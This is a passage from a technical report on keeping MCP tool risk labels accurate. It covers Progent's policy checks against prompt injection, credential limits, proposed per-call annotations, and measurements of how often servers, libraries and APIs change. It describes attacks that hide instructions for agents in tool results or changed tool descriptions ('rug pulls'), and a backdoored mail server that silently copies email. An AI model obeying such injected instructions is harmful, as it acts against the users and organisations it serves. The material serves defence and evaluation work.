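A label has to cover every call a tool might receive, including calls the agent will never make. Just before a call, the client can check the exact arguments, the server's address and what the agent has already read in the session. It can then allow a call that archives one ticket but block one that archives four hundred.

The session's history can matter more than the tool, and a label on a single tool can't express rules that depend on that history. Model Context Protocol's example of a useful rule is to block tools that reach the outside world once a session has accessed private data.

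Other limits don't depend on understanding the tool. In *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, the developer gyorgy gives the example of a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and networks. If a tool marked read-only tries to write outside the sandbox, the sandbox stops it regardless of the annotation. The protocol's maintainers also recommend network controls or sandboxing, rather than annotations, for anyone who needs to be sure that a tool can't send data out.

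### How Progent checks a call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a policy. The policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under conditions on the arguments. In a simplified version of their notation, the policy for one task might be:

```
forbid archive_ticket when ticket_id in ["1001", "1002"]
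allow  archive_ticket when ticket_id match "^1[0-9]{3}$"
```

Progent applies "forbid" rules first, so it blocks archiving ticket 1001 and allows archiving ticket 1500. It also blocks any call that no rule allows, including every call to a tool the policy doesn't mention. The agent normally receives an error message with the reason and can try something else. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

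A language model does write the policy, as follows.

1. The model reads the user's request and the definitions of the available tools, and writes an initial policy.
2. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy may need an update. It doesn't see the tool's result at this point, because the result could contain an attacker's instructions.
3. If an update seems necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
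4. A solver, which is a program that can test a logical statement for all possible values, works out whether the new policy allows any call that the old one blocked.
5. If it doesn't, Progent applies the new policy automatically. If it does, the change needs approval from a person or from a setting the user has chosen.

Progent automatically applies a new policy only if the current policy already allows every call the new one would allow. Allowing any additional call requires approval. An organisation can also add fixed rules that apply to every task and that the model's rules can't override.

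This design helps with stale labels because each policy is written at the start of its task. If the publisher of archive_ticket adds a purge option, the model that writes the next policy can read about it in the current definition. But Shi and colleagues treat everything that model reads in the first step as trusted. After a rug pull, the tool description could contain instructions aimed at the model.

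### Evaluations of Progent

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data that tools return. With GPT-4o, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% without making the agent noticeably worse at its tasks. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, they automatically approved every policy expansion to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates were expansions, and when a person reviewed those and the initial policy, no attack succeeded.

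AgentDojo's tasks may have suited Progent, since only 6 of the 97 require an agent to change its plan as it learns more. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which makes this point, introduces 60 tasks that all require such changes, with an average of 33 tools and seven steps. On these tasks with GPT-4o, Progent held attack success to 1.69%, compared with 37.80% for an undefended agent. But it also lowered the agent's task success rate without attacks from 53.33% to 6.67%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, that rate fell from 51.67% to 25.00%.

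Li and colleagues found that Progent struggled to assign accurate permissions over larger sets of tools. Over a long task, the errors built up until Progent blocked almost every useful tool. The study used older models, partly because newer ones had probably seen the standard attack in training. A better model might write better policies, but a company would need to test that on its own tasks.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in a small test by a security company. With a small open model, Progent stopped most attacks, including some aimed at the model that writes the policy, but the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed many more model calls. The team warns that its attack may simply have been weak.

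### What a rule takes for granted

In these experiments, attackers mainly controlled the data an agent reads, so the results show how well Progent resists injected instructions. None of the experiments changed a tool's behaviour while keeping its name, so they don't show how well Progent handles such a change.

A call to archive ticket 1500 looks the same before and after the library starts deleting tickets permanently. A rule that allows the call and the label "reversible write" both depend on staff being able to restore an archived ticket, so they go out of date together. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, and a changed archive_ticket causes harm within those permissions.

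Their ASB results show how much the approach depends on tool names. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of harmless tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could tell them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* notes more generally that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies.

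New arguments also cause problems, because a condition in the notation above restricts only the arguments it mentions. The second rule would therefore allow a call with ticket_id set to 1500 and purge set to true, even though the rule's author didn't know about purge. A safer rule lists the permitted arguments and rejects all others, but it also blocks harmless additions.

Checking the destination has a similar weakness. A rule can restrict the recipients named in a call to an email tool, but the postmark-mcp backdoor would have passed this check because the server added its blind copy after any such check would have run.

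### Annotations that vary between calls

Instead of inferring what a call means, a client could ask the server just before making it. Sam Morrow of GitHub has proposed a way to do this under the name SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*. The client would send the tool's name and the intended arguments in a new tools/resolve request:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/resolve",
  "params": {
    "name": "archive_ticket",
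    "arguments": { "ticket_id": "1500", "purge": false }
  }
}
```

The server would return the tool's definition with annotations for that particular call. Here destructiveHint could be false, but it would be true if the same request set purge to true.

The main argument for the proposal is that a fixed annotation has to describe the worst case. A file tool that can both read and delete must be labeled destructive, even for calls that only read. Users then have to confirm harmless calls, and models may avoid the tool. Fixed annotations would remain as a fallback, so existing clients and servers would keep working. A client that wouldn't prompt the user anyway could skip the extra request.

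One reviewer, connor4312, likes the idea but asks what happens if the returned definition contains a different input schema, which could invalidate the arguments the agent has just prepared. gyorgy's more basic objection is that a server that gives false information in its tool list can also do so in its reply to tools/resolve. Until the protocol has such a request, gyorgy recommends giving each action its own tool so that a fixed annotation is accurate for every call, which requires more definitions but no extra request.

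This would help with stale labels because the publisher would provide a recent statement about the specific call. That statement would cover the purge option but not the library's new default. The publisher doesn't know about that change, so its server would still describe an ordinary archive call as harmless.

It is still undecided whether Model Context Protocol should have annotations that change between invocations. The protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, includes this question and lists the proposal as a draft. Morrow is one of the two facilitators of the group that will discuss it. The group can recommend an answer, but any change has to go through the protocol's formal proposal process.

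### A credential as an upper limit

A narrow credential works without anyone describing the tool correctly. The server presents the credential with each request to the helpdesk service, and the service refuses any operation the credential doesn't permit. This gives an upper limit on what the tool can do through that account:

worst effect of any call ≤ worst effect of any operation the credential permits

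A new definition, new code or a new library can change the left side but not the right. If a company bases the label on the right side, these changes can't make it understate what happens in the account.

If the company removed the right to delete from archive_ticket's credential, the service would refuse the library's permanent deletions. The agent would fail to tidy the queue, which is annoying but does no lasting harm.

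The narrower credential wouldn't stop the service from erasing archived tickets after 30 days, because the credential permits archiving and the service erases the tickets under its own rules. Taking away the right to archive would prevent this but make the tool useless. The company could instead save its own copy of each ticket before archiving it.

The table shows how three limits would handle the five changes. The rule in the second column accepts only a ticket number, and the network limit lets a locally run server connect only to the helpdesk service.

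| Change | Rule on the call | Credential without delete rights | Network limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purge option added | Blocks it | Blocks it | No effect |
| Email to the customer | No effect | No effect, unless the helpdesk service sends the email and requires a separate permission | Blocks it if the server uses a separate mail service |
| Library deletes by default | No effect | Blocks it | No effect |
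| Erasure after 30 days | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Wider credential | No effect, because a ticket number doesn't reveal the queue | No effect, because erasure in the privacy queue follows from archiving | No effect |

The upper limit applies only to one account. A server may hold other credentials, and a remote server can copy any ticket text it receives elsewhere. The credential can limit which tickets the server reads, but not what the server's operator does with them.

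### Coarse scopes and changing meanings

Services usually divide permissions into scopes, which are named bundles of rights such as "manage tickets". If the helpdesk service put archiving and deleting in the same scope, the company couldn't grant one without the other, so the upper limit for archive_ticket would be an irreversible write.

SamMorrowDrums wants GitHub's own MCP server to read public code repositories without asking for GitHub's broad "repo" scope, and to ask for it only when a user wants a private repository. With one scope per tool, he has to ask everybody for the broad scope. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Scopes Working Group Meeting* (2026) gives the same server as an example where the required scope depends on the tool's arguments as well as the tool. The working group exists partly because the protocol has no guidance on how developers should define or manage scopes for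 tools.

A credential limit can also go stale, just as a label can, because the service can change what a scope permits. If the service added bulk deletion to "manage tickets", every existing credential with that scope would be able to delete tickets in bulk without anyone reissuing it.

Supporters of the fourth view can reply that the limit needs fewer assumptions. The label "reversible write" depends on all five inputs, while a credential-based limit depends only on the credential and the remote service. The company has to know which operations the credential permits and what the service does in response, but it doesn't have to trust or even see the server's code. This is a considerable advantage with a remote server, though it is weakest when the service itself changes, as the 30-day rule shows.

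### Labels as defaults, credentials as limits

A company can use the stored label to decide whether a call normally needs approval, and a narrow credential to limit the damage if the label is wrong. The Model Context Protocol describes a similar role for annotations, as one input among several to software that enforces a company's rules. The annotations don't have to be perfectly reliable if that software checks them against other evidence.

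MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) gives a working example of this approach. The proxy combines annotations with its quarantine for changed tools and the permissions in each agent's access token. MCPProxy also points to a proposed annotation, reversibleHint, which would indicate whether a tool's effects are reversible.

For archive_ticket, the company could keep the label "reversible write", let ordinary calls run without approval, and remove the tool's permission to delete. The client would reject any argument the analyst hadn't seen. A tool with this label shouldn't attempt deletions, so if the service blocked one, the company would also learn that something had changed. It could then have somebody re-analyze the tool and require approval for every call until that was done.

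If the service offers only a broad scope and the server's code can't be inspected, the credential can't make up for a mistaken label. The cautious choice is to label the tool by the worst operation its credential permits, which for archive_ticket would mean asking a person before every call.

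## How often MCP servers change what they advertise

How well each of the four approaches works depends partly on how often tools change. A client that freezes tool definitions will seldom interrupt anyone if publishers rarely edit them. If publishers edit them every week, people will get so many prompts that they may stop reading them, and letting software recompute the label makes more sense.

Several people counted changes in 2026. Some compared entries in the official MCP registry, and others compared the tool definitions in successive releases. A client would hash the tool definitions, but collecting them means getting old software to run, so those studies cover far fewer servers.

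### What the registry census compared

For *Same Name, Different Server*, Obada Kraishan downloaded the whole registry in August 2026. It listed 21,643 servers and 72,606 versions, the oldest from September 2025. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared each version with the next, making 37,160 comparisons, and looked for differences in the description, packages and remote addresses fields.

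Suppose the publisher of the helpdesk server also runs it as a hosted service and registers these two versions, shortened here:

```json
{
  "version": "1.2.3",
  "description": "Manage support tickets",
  "remotes": [{ "url": "https://helpdesk.host-a.example/mcp" }]
}
```

```json
{
  "version": "1.2.4",
  "description": "Search, tag and archive support tickets",
  "remotes": [{ "url": "https://helpdesk.host-b.example/mcp" }]
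}
```

Kraishan would count two changes here, a rewritten description and a new host. Both are "silent semantic" changes in the census because the server keeps its name while its meaning or destination changes. A change is "additive" if the publisher adds a package or address and keeps the old one, and "breaking" if the publisher removes one.

The published percentages are shares of the 8,900 servers with several versions. A server with a single version can't show a change, so the shares of the whole registry are much smaller:

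| Change, at least once | Servers | Share of multi-version servers | Share of all servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | 4,547 | 51.1% | 21.0% |
| Any silent change | about 3,612 | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% | 4.6% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% | 4.3% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% | 3.9% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% | 2.7% |
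| Remote address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% | 1.7% |

Every rewritten description counts as a "silent" change, even if the publisher only corrected a spelling mistake, so the term doesn't imply concealment. About nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had a rewritten description. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) notes that the registry limits this text to 100 characters. It summarises the server and is separate from the tool descriptions that a model reads when it chooses a tool.

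Because the registry holds no tool definitions, the census can't show how often a definition hash would change. None of the five changes to archive_ticket would appear in the census. The purge option and the customer emails might lead the publisher to register a new version number, but Kraishan didn't count a new number as a change.

### When entries change

Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was 0 days and the mean was 10.3 days. The median gap between changed versions was one day. Kraishan concludes that a user's review at installation typically describes a server that had already changed the same day. But this applies only to the fifth of the registry that changed, and only to people who reviewed the first version, since someone who installs a server a month later reviews the corrected entry.

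Many of these early changes are probably corrections. Publishers can't edit a registry entry after publication, so they have to publish another version to fix a mistake.

Bharti followed the same registry through 120 snapshots between 30 April and 28 July 2026 and also found that servers change more often when they are new. Among new servers observed for the whole period, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. Changes were also concentrated in a few servers. About three quarters never changed, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes.

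This concentration makes it easy to overestimate how many servers change. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. If each day's changes fell on servers at random, the share that had changed after 30 days would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%

Bharti's direct count was 11.9%, lower than the simple calculation suggests, because the same servers kept changing. Only 3.3% had a new description after 30 days. Bharti runs a commercial service that scans registry descriptions, so has an interest in how often they need rechecking, but the direct count is the lower figure, and the data and code are public.

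The same caution applies to λ, the yearly rate of label-changing updates in the earlier formula for stale labels. The rate can be 0.2 even if fewer than a fifth of tools change each year, because a few tools may change repeatedly while the rest stay the same. In that case, a company could reduce its stale time considerably by checking those few more often.

The registry is also young. It grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers during Bharti's study, so most of the servers in Kraishan's census were less than four months old. The share of servers that have changed at least once will probably rise as they age, even if publishers make fewer changes each month.

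### Servers that move to another host

A new host is the most important change in the census for a consequence label, because the server at the new address may run different code. A label inferred from the old server doesn't carry over until somebody has checked the new one.

Kraishan found 441 such moves across 370 servers and describes them as the closest thing to a rug pull that registry data can show. Kraishan considers most of them "surely routine migrations" and doesn't claim that any were malicious. A publisher might have left a hosting company or bought a domain. But this is a judgement about likely motives, because Kraishan didn't contact any of the servers, and a migration and a takeover look the same in the registry data.

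Kraishan also searched 69,027 tool declarations from public source code for hidden instructions to the model, such as an order to read a password file first, and found none. This gives some support to the innocent explanation, but the search could have missed disguised instructions and couldn't cover remote servers with private code.

A client can protect itself with an endpoint pin, which stores the approved host and blocks any other until a person agrees. The host changed in 441 of 37,160 version changes, so the pin would block about 1.2% of updates. The rate must be higher among servers that list a remote address, since the others have no host to change. One server had published 1,159 versions, but limiting every server to 20 comparisons barely altered the overall share of updates that changed the host.

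This alarm is rare enough that acting on it takes little effort, and a person can usually resolve it by asking the publisher or reading its website. Kraishan recommends that the registry treat a new host as a breaking release that requires fresh consent.

An endpoint pin still misses many changes. An operator can move a service to different machines behind the same host name, or replace every tool without moving anything. A client that copied a server's address into its settings at installation may also never check the registry again, and will keep sending calls to that address after the publisher has left it. If somebody else later acquires the old host name, the client will connect to that person's server and the pin will still match.

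### Changing entries and security findings

Kraishan also scanned the servers' source code for patterns that suggest a security weakness. The most common serious finding was a server open to the network without proper protection, for instance with authentication switched off.

Among the 6,699 multi-version servers with code to scan, the odds of a high-severity finding were 2.96 times as high for those with a silent change as for the rest (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). Odds are the number of servers with a finding divided by the number without one. For example, if 8% of servers without a silent change had a finding, this ratio would mean that about 20% of servers with a silent change had one.

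The changes themselves are unlikely to cause the weaknesses, because rewriting a 100-character summary can't switch off a server's authentication. Kraishan suggests that both the changes and the weaknesses come from immature development practices. Age may also contribute, because older repositories had more findings and older servers have had more time to change their entries. The comparison doesn't adjust for age or the amount of code. The scanner also makes many mistakes, and a manual check of 294 findings confirmed only 56%.

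A company could reasonably review a server sooner if its registry entry is edited often, but it can't infer from those edits what the server's tools can do.

### Valid version numbers

People who want to rely on publishers can cite Kin Lane's *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You* (2026). Lane, who writes the API Evangelist blog, examined 66,954 registry records from 20,359 servers in August 2026 and found that 96.9% of the version strings were valid semantic versions. The registry recommends this format but doesn't require it, so publishers were evidently willing to follow optional advice.

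Lane argues that the advice is inadequate. A publisher can mark a whole server as deprecated, but cannot mark a single tool or record the date it will stop working. About 1.5% of servers use the deprecation status. Lane looked at 369 repositories for MCP servers that companies publish for their own products, and found only one whose README mentions a planned end of service.

If the protocol had a convention for versioning individual tools, many publishers might adopt it as readily as they adopted the number format. But a correctly formatted version number doesn't show whether a release changes a tool's worst effect. Lane also notes that semantic versioning has no rule that applies when a publisher rewrites a tool's description, even though this can change when and how models call the tool. Of the 61,097 tools in Lane's catalogue, 58,937 have a description.

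Lane also found that 59.5% of servers had only one published version, and Kraishan's figures give almost the same share, 58.9%. Many of these servers had only just joined the registry. The registry also understates how often servers change, because the operator of a remote server can replace its code without registering a new version, and a publisher can release a new package on npm without updating the registry entry.

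### Tool definitions across releases

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the tools themselves in *MCPEvol-Bench*. They were building a test of how well agents cope when tools change, so they first studied how real tools had changed. They collected server names from several directories, downloaded 1,461 servers with their version histories from npm, and kept the 515 they could get to run. These had 9,273 versions and 6,436 distinct tools.

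By the latest version, publishers had modified 32.5% of the tools in a server's first version and deprecated another 22.1%, for a total of 54.6%. Suppose a user approved every tool in the first version and then moved straight to the latest. A client that hashes tool definitions would find a mismatch for each modified tool, while most of the deprecated tools would be missing from the list. The user would have to reapprove about 42% of the tools that weren't deprecated (32.5 divided by 77.9).

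A user who installed every release would see at least as many mismatches, because a publisher can edit the same tool several times. New tools would also need approval, and the average server gained tools over its history.

Liu and colleagues also sorted the changes by type. The same six types were the most common in npm releases and among remote servers on Smithery, a hosting platform:

- The publisher rewrites a tool's description.
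- The publisher adds a new tool.
- The publisher rewrites the description of a parameter.
- The publisher adds an optional parameter.
- The publisher replaces a tool with a new implementation.
- The publisher rewrites a tool's description and adds an optional parameter at the same time.

The most dangerous visible change in the archive_ticket example is the purge option, which is an optional parameter. Changes of this type are common, and they also include harmless ones such as a parameter that limits the number of search results. Publishers on npm mostly rewrote tool descriptions and added tools, while operators on Smithery more often adjusted parameters. Liu and colleagues think operators avoid larger changes to keep a running service stable.

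The study probably overstates how much a typical server changes. Nearly two thirds of the downloaded servers dropped out, many perhaps because their publishers had abandoned them, and an abandoned server no longer changes. The histories also differ in length, so the 54.6% can't be turned into a yearly rate.

*SchemaCaps* gives a rate per release. It covers 565 updates to 39 server packages between January 2025 and September 2026, and counts how often the full definition of an existing tool changed:

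| Servers | Updates | Changed definitions | Average per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official reference servers | 337 | 109 | 0.3 |
| Popular third-party servers | 228 | 1,895 | 8.3 |
| All | 565 | 2,004 | 3.5 |

Publishers also added 907 tools in these updates, and each would need a first approval. The changes often came in batches. For example, the publisher of a server for automating mobile phones added the same two parameters to 37 tools. A client that keeps one hash per tool would raise 37 alarms for this one edit, so it should group them for the reviewer.

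The sample consists of official servers and some of the most downloaded third-party ones, and *SchemaCaps* warns against treating its results as a rate for all MCP servers. The sample also excludes remote servers reached over the web, so it can't show how often their operators change definitions.

### Remote servers that stop responding

Liu and colleagues tested 1,869 remote servers on Smithery once a week. In the first week 72.7% of them worked, and by the twelfth only 52.0% did. The most common errors were "Bad Request" and "Internal Server Error", which they attribute to updates that left parts of a server incompatible with each other. That is plausible for internal errors, but a server may also return "Bad Request" because the test didn't supply settings it requires.

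*Exposed by Design* (2026), a security scan of MCP servers on the open internet, found that servers disappeared much faster. Of 464 servers that responded in one run, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable about three days later. The scan included many short-lived deployments on shared hosting platforms, including servers their owners may never have meant others to use.

Registry entries last much longer than these services. By the end of Bharti's study, only 133 servers had disappeared from the registry, or 0.7% of the final total. A client therefore can't treat a current entry as a sign that the server still works.

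A label may be stale when a server returns from an outage, because the operator may have repaired the server with new code or libraries. If the host and tool definitions are the same as before, neither an endpoint pin nor a definition hash will detect the change. The outage alone doesn't make the label stale, because an agent can't change anything through a server that doesn't respond. A company that recomputes labels could treat a long outage as a trigger for re-analysis.

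### Why the percentages differ

The 51.1% in Kraishan's census and the 54.6% in MCPEvol-Bench look like two measurements of the same thing, but they have almost nothing in common:

| Source | Population | What counts as a change | Period | Check it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Same Name, Different Server* | 8,900 registry servers with several versions | Any difference in a server's description, packages or addresses | Up to 11 months | Endpoint pin |
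| Bharti | Registry servers present at the start of each 30-day window | Any difference in a server's registry entry | 30 days | Hash of the registry entry |
| Lane | 20,359 registry servers | Publication of a further version | Until August 2026 | Neither a definition hash nor an endpoint pin |
| Liu and colleagues | Original tools of 515 npm servers | A tool modified or gone by the latest version | Each server's whole history | Definition hash |
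| *SchemaCaps* | Existing tools in 39 server packages | A tool's definition differs from the previous release | 21 months | Definition hash |

The results depend heavily on what is counted. Kraishan counts a server once however often it changes, while *SchemaCaps* counts every changed tool in every update, so a server with 40 tools can add 40 to the total in one day. Longer periods also give higher shares, which is one reason Bharti's 11.9% is so far below Kraishan's 51.1%. Kraishan's figure also leaves out every server that published only once.

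On this evidence, an endpoint pin would rarely raise an alarm. A definition hash would raise them often for a few busy servers and seldom for the rest. Neither would detect a change in behaviour if the definition and address stayed the same, which may have happened with some of the seven tools whose responses changed in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. The counts are not broken down by consequence class, so they can be used to estimate the number of alarms but not how many labels would be stale.

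In *SchemaCaps*, third-party servers changed about 25 times as many definitions per update, on average, as official ones. With differences this large, a company would learn more from its own servers than from any of these averages. It could store the tool definitions it receives for a few months and count the mismatches for each server before deciding which servers to block automatically.

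## How often libraries and web APIs change what they do

A tool's definition can stay the same for years while the libraries and web services beneath it change. Definition hashes, endpoint pins and counts of changed definitions don't cover these layers.

Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2025), in *From REST to MCP*, measured how many MCP servers depend on a web service. They started with the 345 servers in the official catalogue on 31 July 2025 and kept the 116 whose vendors publish a REST API and whose code had at least ten stars on GitHub. A REST API is the most common kind of web interface, in which a program sends requests such as GET or DELETE to web addresses. For each tool, the researchers traced the code from the function that receives the call to the point where it first contacts an outside service. Of the 114 servers they could analyse, 101 (88.6%) used the vendor's REST API,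 87 of them for every tool and 14 for only some.

The share among all official servers is probably lower, because the sample includes only vendors with a public REST API. Of the 279 catalogue entries with usable code, 165 came from such vendors.

In 80 of the 87 fully dependent servers, every tool was a thin wrapper that turns its arguments into a request, sends it and returns the response. Such a wrapper has no logic of its own to offset a change in the service, such as the 30-day erasure rule.

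### Interface breaks in libraries

Most research on library changes is about whether a new release breaks programs that used the old one. For a compiled language such as Java or Go, software can compare the functions each release offers. If the new release removes a function or changes the type of a parameter, programs that relied on it may fail. Semantic versioning allows such breaks only when the first number in the version rises, or while that number is still zero.

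Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser tested the convention on Maven Central, the main public repository for Java libraries. They published their study in 2017, but their data ended in 2011. They concluded that breaking changes were widespread regardless of version numbers and significantly affected client programs, although compliance with the convention was improving.

In *Breaking Bad?*, Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues (2021) repeated the study and reached a milder conclusion. They wrote a more accurate comparison program, because the original had not been developed since 2005 and other researchers had ranked it the least sound of nine. They also excluded packages that nobody uses as libraries and added seven years of data. Of 119,879 upgrades, 83.4% followed the convention. Among the upgrades that should have been compatible, 20.1% contained a break, and this share fell from 67.7% in 2005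 to 16.0% in 2018. Only 7.9% of client programs used anything that broke.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem*, compared releases of 5,604 Go libraries:

| Number that rose | Upgrades | Upgrades with an interface break | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,926 | 1,147 | 59.6% |
| Second | 16,305 | 6,173 | 37.9% |
| Third | 43,222 | 10,836 | 25.1% |
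| Any, with the first number still at zero | 63,079 | 17,904 | 28.4% |

The convention forbids breaking changes when only the second or third part of the version number rises, but 28.6% of such upgrades contained one. Li, Wu and colleagues also report that 86.3% of all upgrades complied. That rate is higher because about half of the upgrades came from libraries still at version zero, which can't violate the convention.

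A rise in a version's first number would be a poor trigger for re-analysis. Among Go libraries past version zero, 18,156 upgrades broke the interface, and in 94% of them the first number didn't rise. Smaller releases are about 31 times as common as major ones, so they account for most of the breaks even though each is less likely to contain one. The trigger would also cause unnecessary work, because about 40% of major upgrades had no interface break. A company that compares exact versions or lock-file hashes avoids missing the breaks in smaller releases, but it has to examine more releases.

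Both sets of results are several years old, and both show improvement. In Go, overall compliance rose from 63.7% in September 2018 to 92.2% in March 2023, so the averages for the whole period probably overstate the current rate of violations.

### A break in the interface or in the behaviour

Suppose the maintainers of the helpdesk library make this edit, shown in a simplified form:

```diff
- function remove(ticketId, { permanent = false } = {}) {
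+ function remove(ticketId, { permanent = true } = {}) {
```

The function's name and parameters are unchanged, so a comparison of interfaces finds no break. Calls from archive_ticket still succeed, but they now delete tickets permanently. If the maintainers had renamed the function instead, the comparison would have reported a break, and archive_ticket would have failed with an error and deleted nothing.

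Interface studies therefore mostly count changes that make programs fail. A label becomes dangerously stale when the tool keeps working and does something worse. Researchers also look for breaks by running programs' tests or reading what maintainers wrote about a change, and each method would detect different changes to the helpdesk library:

| Change | Comparing interfaces | Running tests | Reading maintainers' notes | Effect on archive_ticket |
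|---|---|---|---|---|
| The remove function gets a new name | Detects it | Detects it if a test calls the function | Detects it if the notes mention it | Stops working |
| Permanent deletion becomes the default | Misses it | Detects it if a test checks whether the ticket still exists | Detects it if the notes mention it | Deletes tickets permanently |
| The error for an unknown ticket has new wording | Misses it | Detects it if a test checks the wording | Detects it if the notes mention it | No lasting effect on any ticket |

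The Go comparison can detect one kind of changed setting, because Li, Wu and colleagues counted a new value for a published constant as a breaking change. If a Go version of the helpdesk library stored its default in such a constant, the comparison would report the change to permanent deletion. It would miss the same change if it were made inside the function's code.

### Behavioural changes in npm packages

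The npm registry matters for MCP because many servers and their libraries come from it. For *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled 381 fairly popular projects and searched their histories for edits that maintainers had described as breaking. They kept 1,519 edits, from 131 projects, that changed the program's code and came with an explanation.

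Of these, 1,034 (68.1%) changed behaviour while leaving the interface as it was. Removing something came a distant second, at 13.9%. Kong and colleagues describe four main ways in which maintainers changed behaviour:

- 231 edits changed how the code handles an option.
- 203 changed what happens when the caller leaves a value out.
- 79 changed what a function returns.
- 42 changed how the code reports errors.

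The 68.1% is a share of the changes that maintainers recognised as breaking and explained, not the share of releases that change behaviour. A release with an unnoticed change in behaviour would not be in the sample.

In another part of the study, Kong and colleagues sampled 16,371 edits of all kinds and ran each project's own tests before and after the edit. About 1% of the edits made passing tests fail. The true share of breaking edits is probably higher, since 19% of the edits that maintainers had documented as breaking caused no test failures.

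Maintainers had documented 165 of the 173 npm breaks that the tests caught. For Java, *Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Mostafa and colleagues that found documentation for only 27.7% of the behavioural incompatibilities it detected. The npm breaks made a project's own tests fail, so their maintainers had an unusually good chance of noticing them. A release note that doesn't mention deletion therefore does not show that deletion works as before.

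*Who Broke Me?* also shows that a library's behaviour can change without causing an error when the changed function is called. In version 3.10.1 of lodash, a widely used JavaScript library, the sample function returned three random elements when a program asked for three. In version 4.17.21, it ignores the number and returns one. JavaScript doesn't check how many arguments a call supplies, so the extra argument causes no error. In a chatbot plugin for coffee-shop polls, the change emptied the list of candidate venues. The plugin's tests failed, but their error messages didn't mention lodash.

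Lodash's maintainers followed convention by raising the major version number from 3 to 4 to warn that the release might break existing code. Developers still had to find out which call had changed.

In a second paper, *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 97 studies, found in an April 2026 search, that cover Java, npm, Python, web APIs and Linux distributions. They conclude that maintainers still routinely put breaking changes into releases whose version numbers indicate compatibility. Of the 21 studies that examine the nature of a break, 18 deal with interfaces and only 9 with behaviour. The reviewers attribute this imbalance to the difficulty of measuring behaviour, not to behavioural breaks being rare.

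### Changed defaults

When a program omits an optional value, it uses the default chosen by the library's maintainers, who can change it in later releases. A new default can easily change what a tool does without any edit to the tool's code.

Montandon, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Unboxing Default Argument Breaking Changes in 1 + 2 Data Science Libraries*, looked for changed default argument values in three Python libraries. They found 77 in Scikit-learn, 11 in Pandas and 5 in NumPy, according to the review by Chen, Bi and colleagues. They judged that 75% of the changes in Scikit-learn, 45% in Pandas and 80% in NumPy altered what the function does. The counts are totals, so they don't show how likely a single release is to change a default.

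One of the changes switched the default for gamma, a setting of a Scikit-learn classifier, from "auto" to "scale". In one example, this raised the model's accuracy from 0.05 to 0.82 with no change to the program's own code. Maintainers presumably intend most default changes as improvements, and Montandon and colleagues found that the main motive was to make the library easier to maintain.

Publishers can document such changes. For example, the release notes for scikit-learn's *Version 0.22.2.post1* list the functions that may produce different models from the same data and parameters. Even so, changed defaults in scikit-learn affected 35% of the client programs that Montandon and colleagues analysed.

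Programmers can guard against changed defaults by setting options explicitly. If the publisher of archive_ticket had written permanent: false in its call to the remove function, the library's new default would have had no effect. A label is likely to go stale where the server relies on the library's default for an option that controls deletion, sharing or overwriting. The analyst who infers the label can list those options in its record and check them first when the library changes.

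### Breaks from indirect libraries

A server's publisher chooses a few libraries, and those depend on many more. In *I depended on you and you broke me*, Venturini, Cogo and colleagues (2023) studied how often changes in libraries break the packages that depend on them, using a random sample of 384 npm packages that had tests. For each release of each package, they worked out which library versions npm would have installed on the release date. They ran the tests on the 3,230 releases where a library had changed, and examined the 1,276 failures by hand to see whether a library had caused them.

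Library changes broke 13.9% of the tested releases, and 11.7% of the packages had at least one release broken this way. These failures came from 64 cases. In 57.8% of the cases, the harmful change was in an indirect library, so a publisher that read the release notes of every library it had chosen would have missed more than half. About 44% of the cases came from releases that raised only the third version number, and about the same share came from releases that raised the second.

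One case closely resembles the helpdesk example. The package assetgraph-builder used assetgraph, which accepted any version 4 release of terser, a program that compresses JavaScript. In version 4.3.0, terser's maintainers enabled by default a setting that wraps certain functions in extra brackets. The tests of assetgraph-builder then failed, although neither its code nor assetgraph's had changed.

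In another case, two harmless changes combined to cause a failure. In November 2015, the maintainers of one library changed the type of object that a function returns. Nothing broke until August 2018, when another library added a stricter check that rejected such objects. An analyst reviewing each library's changes separately could miss an interaction like this, so re-analysis should cover the full set of versions in the lock file.

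Venturini and colleagues found a mention in a changelog, issue report or code discussion for 78.1% of the cases, but these failures were easy to notice, and someone whose tests have just failed has a good reason to file a report. If a library starts deleting tickets permanently and no test tries to restore one, no test fails, and the method wouldn't count the change.

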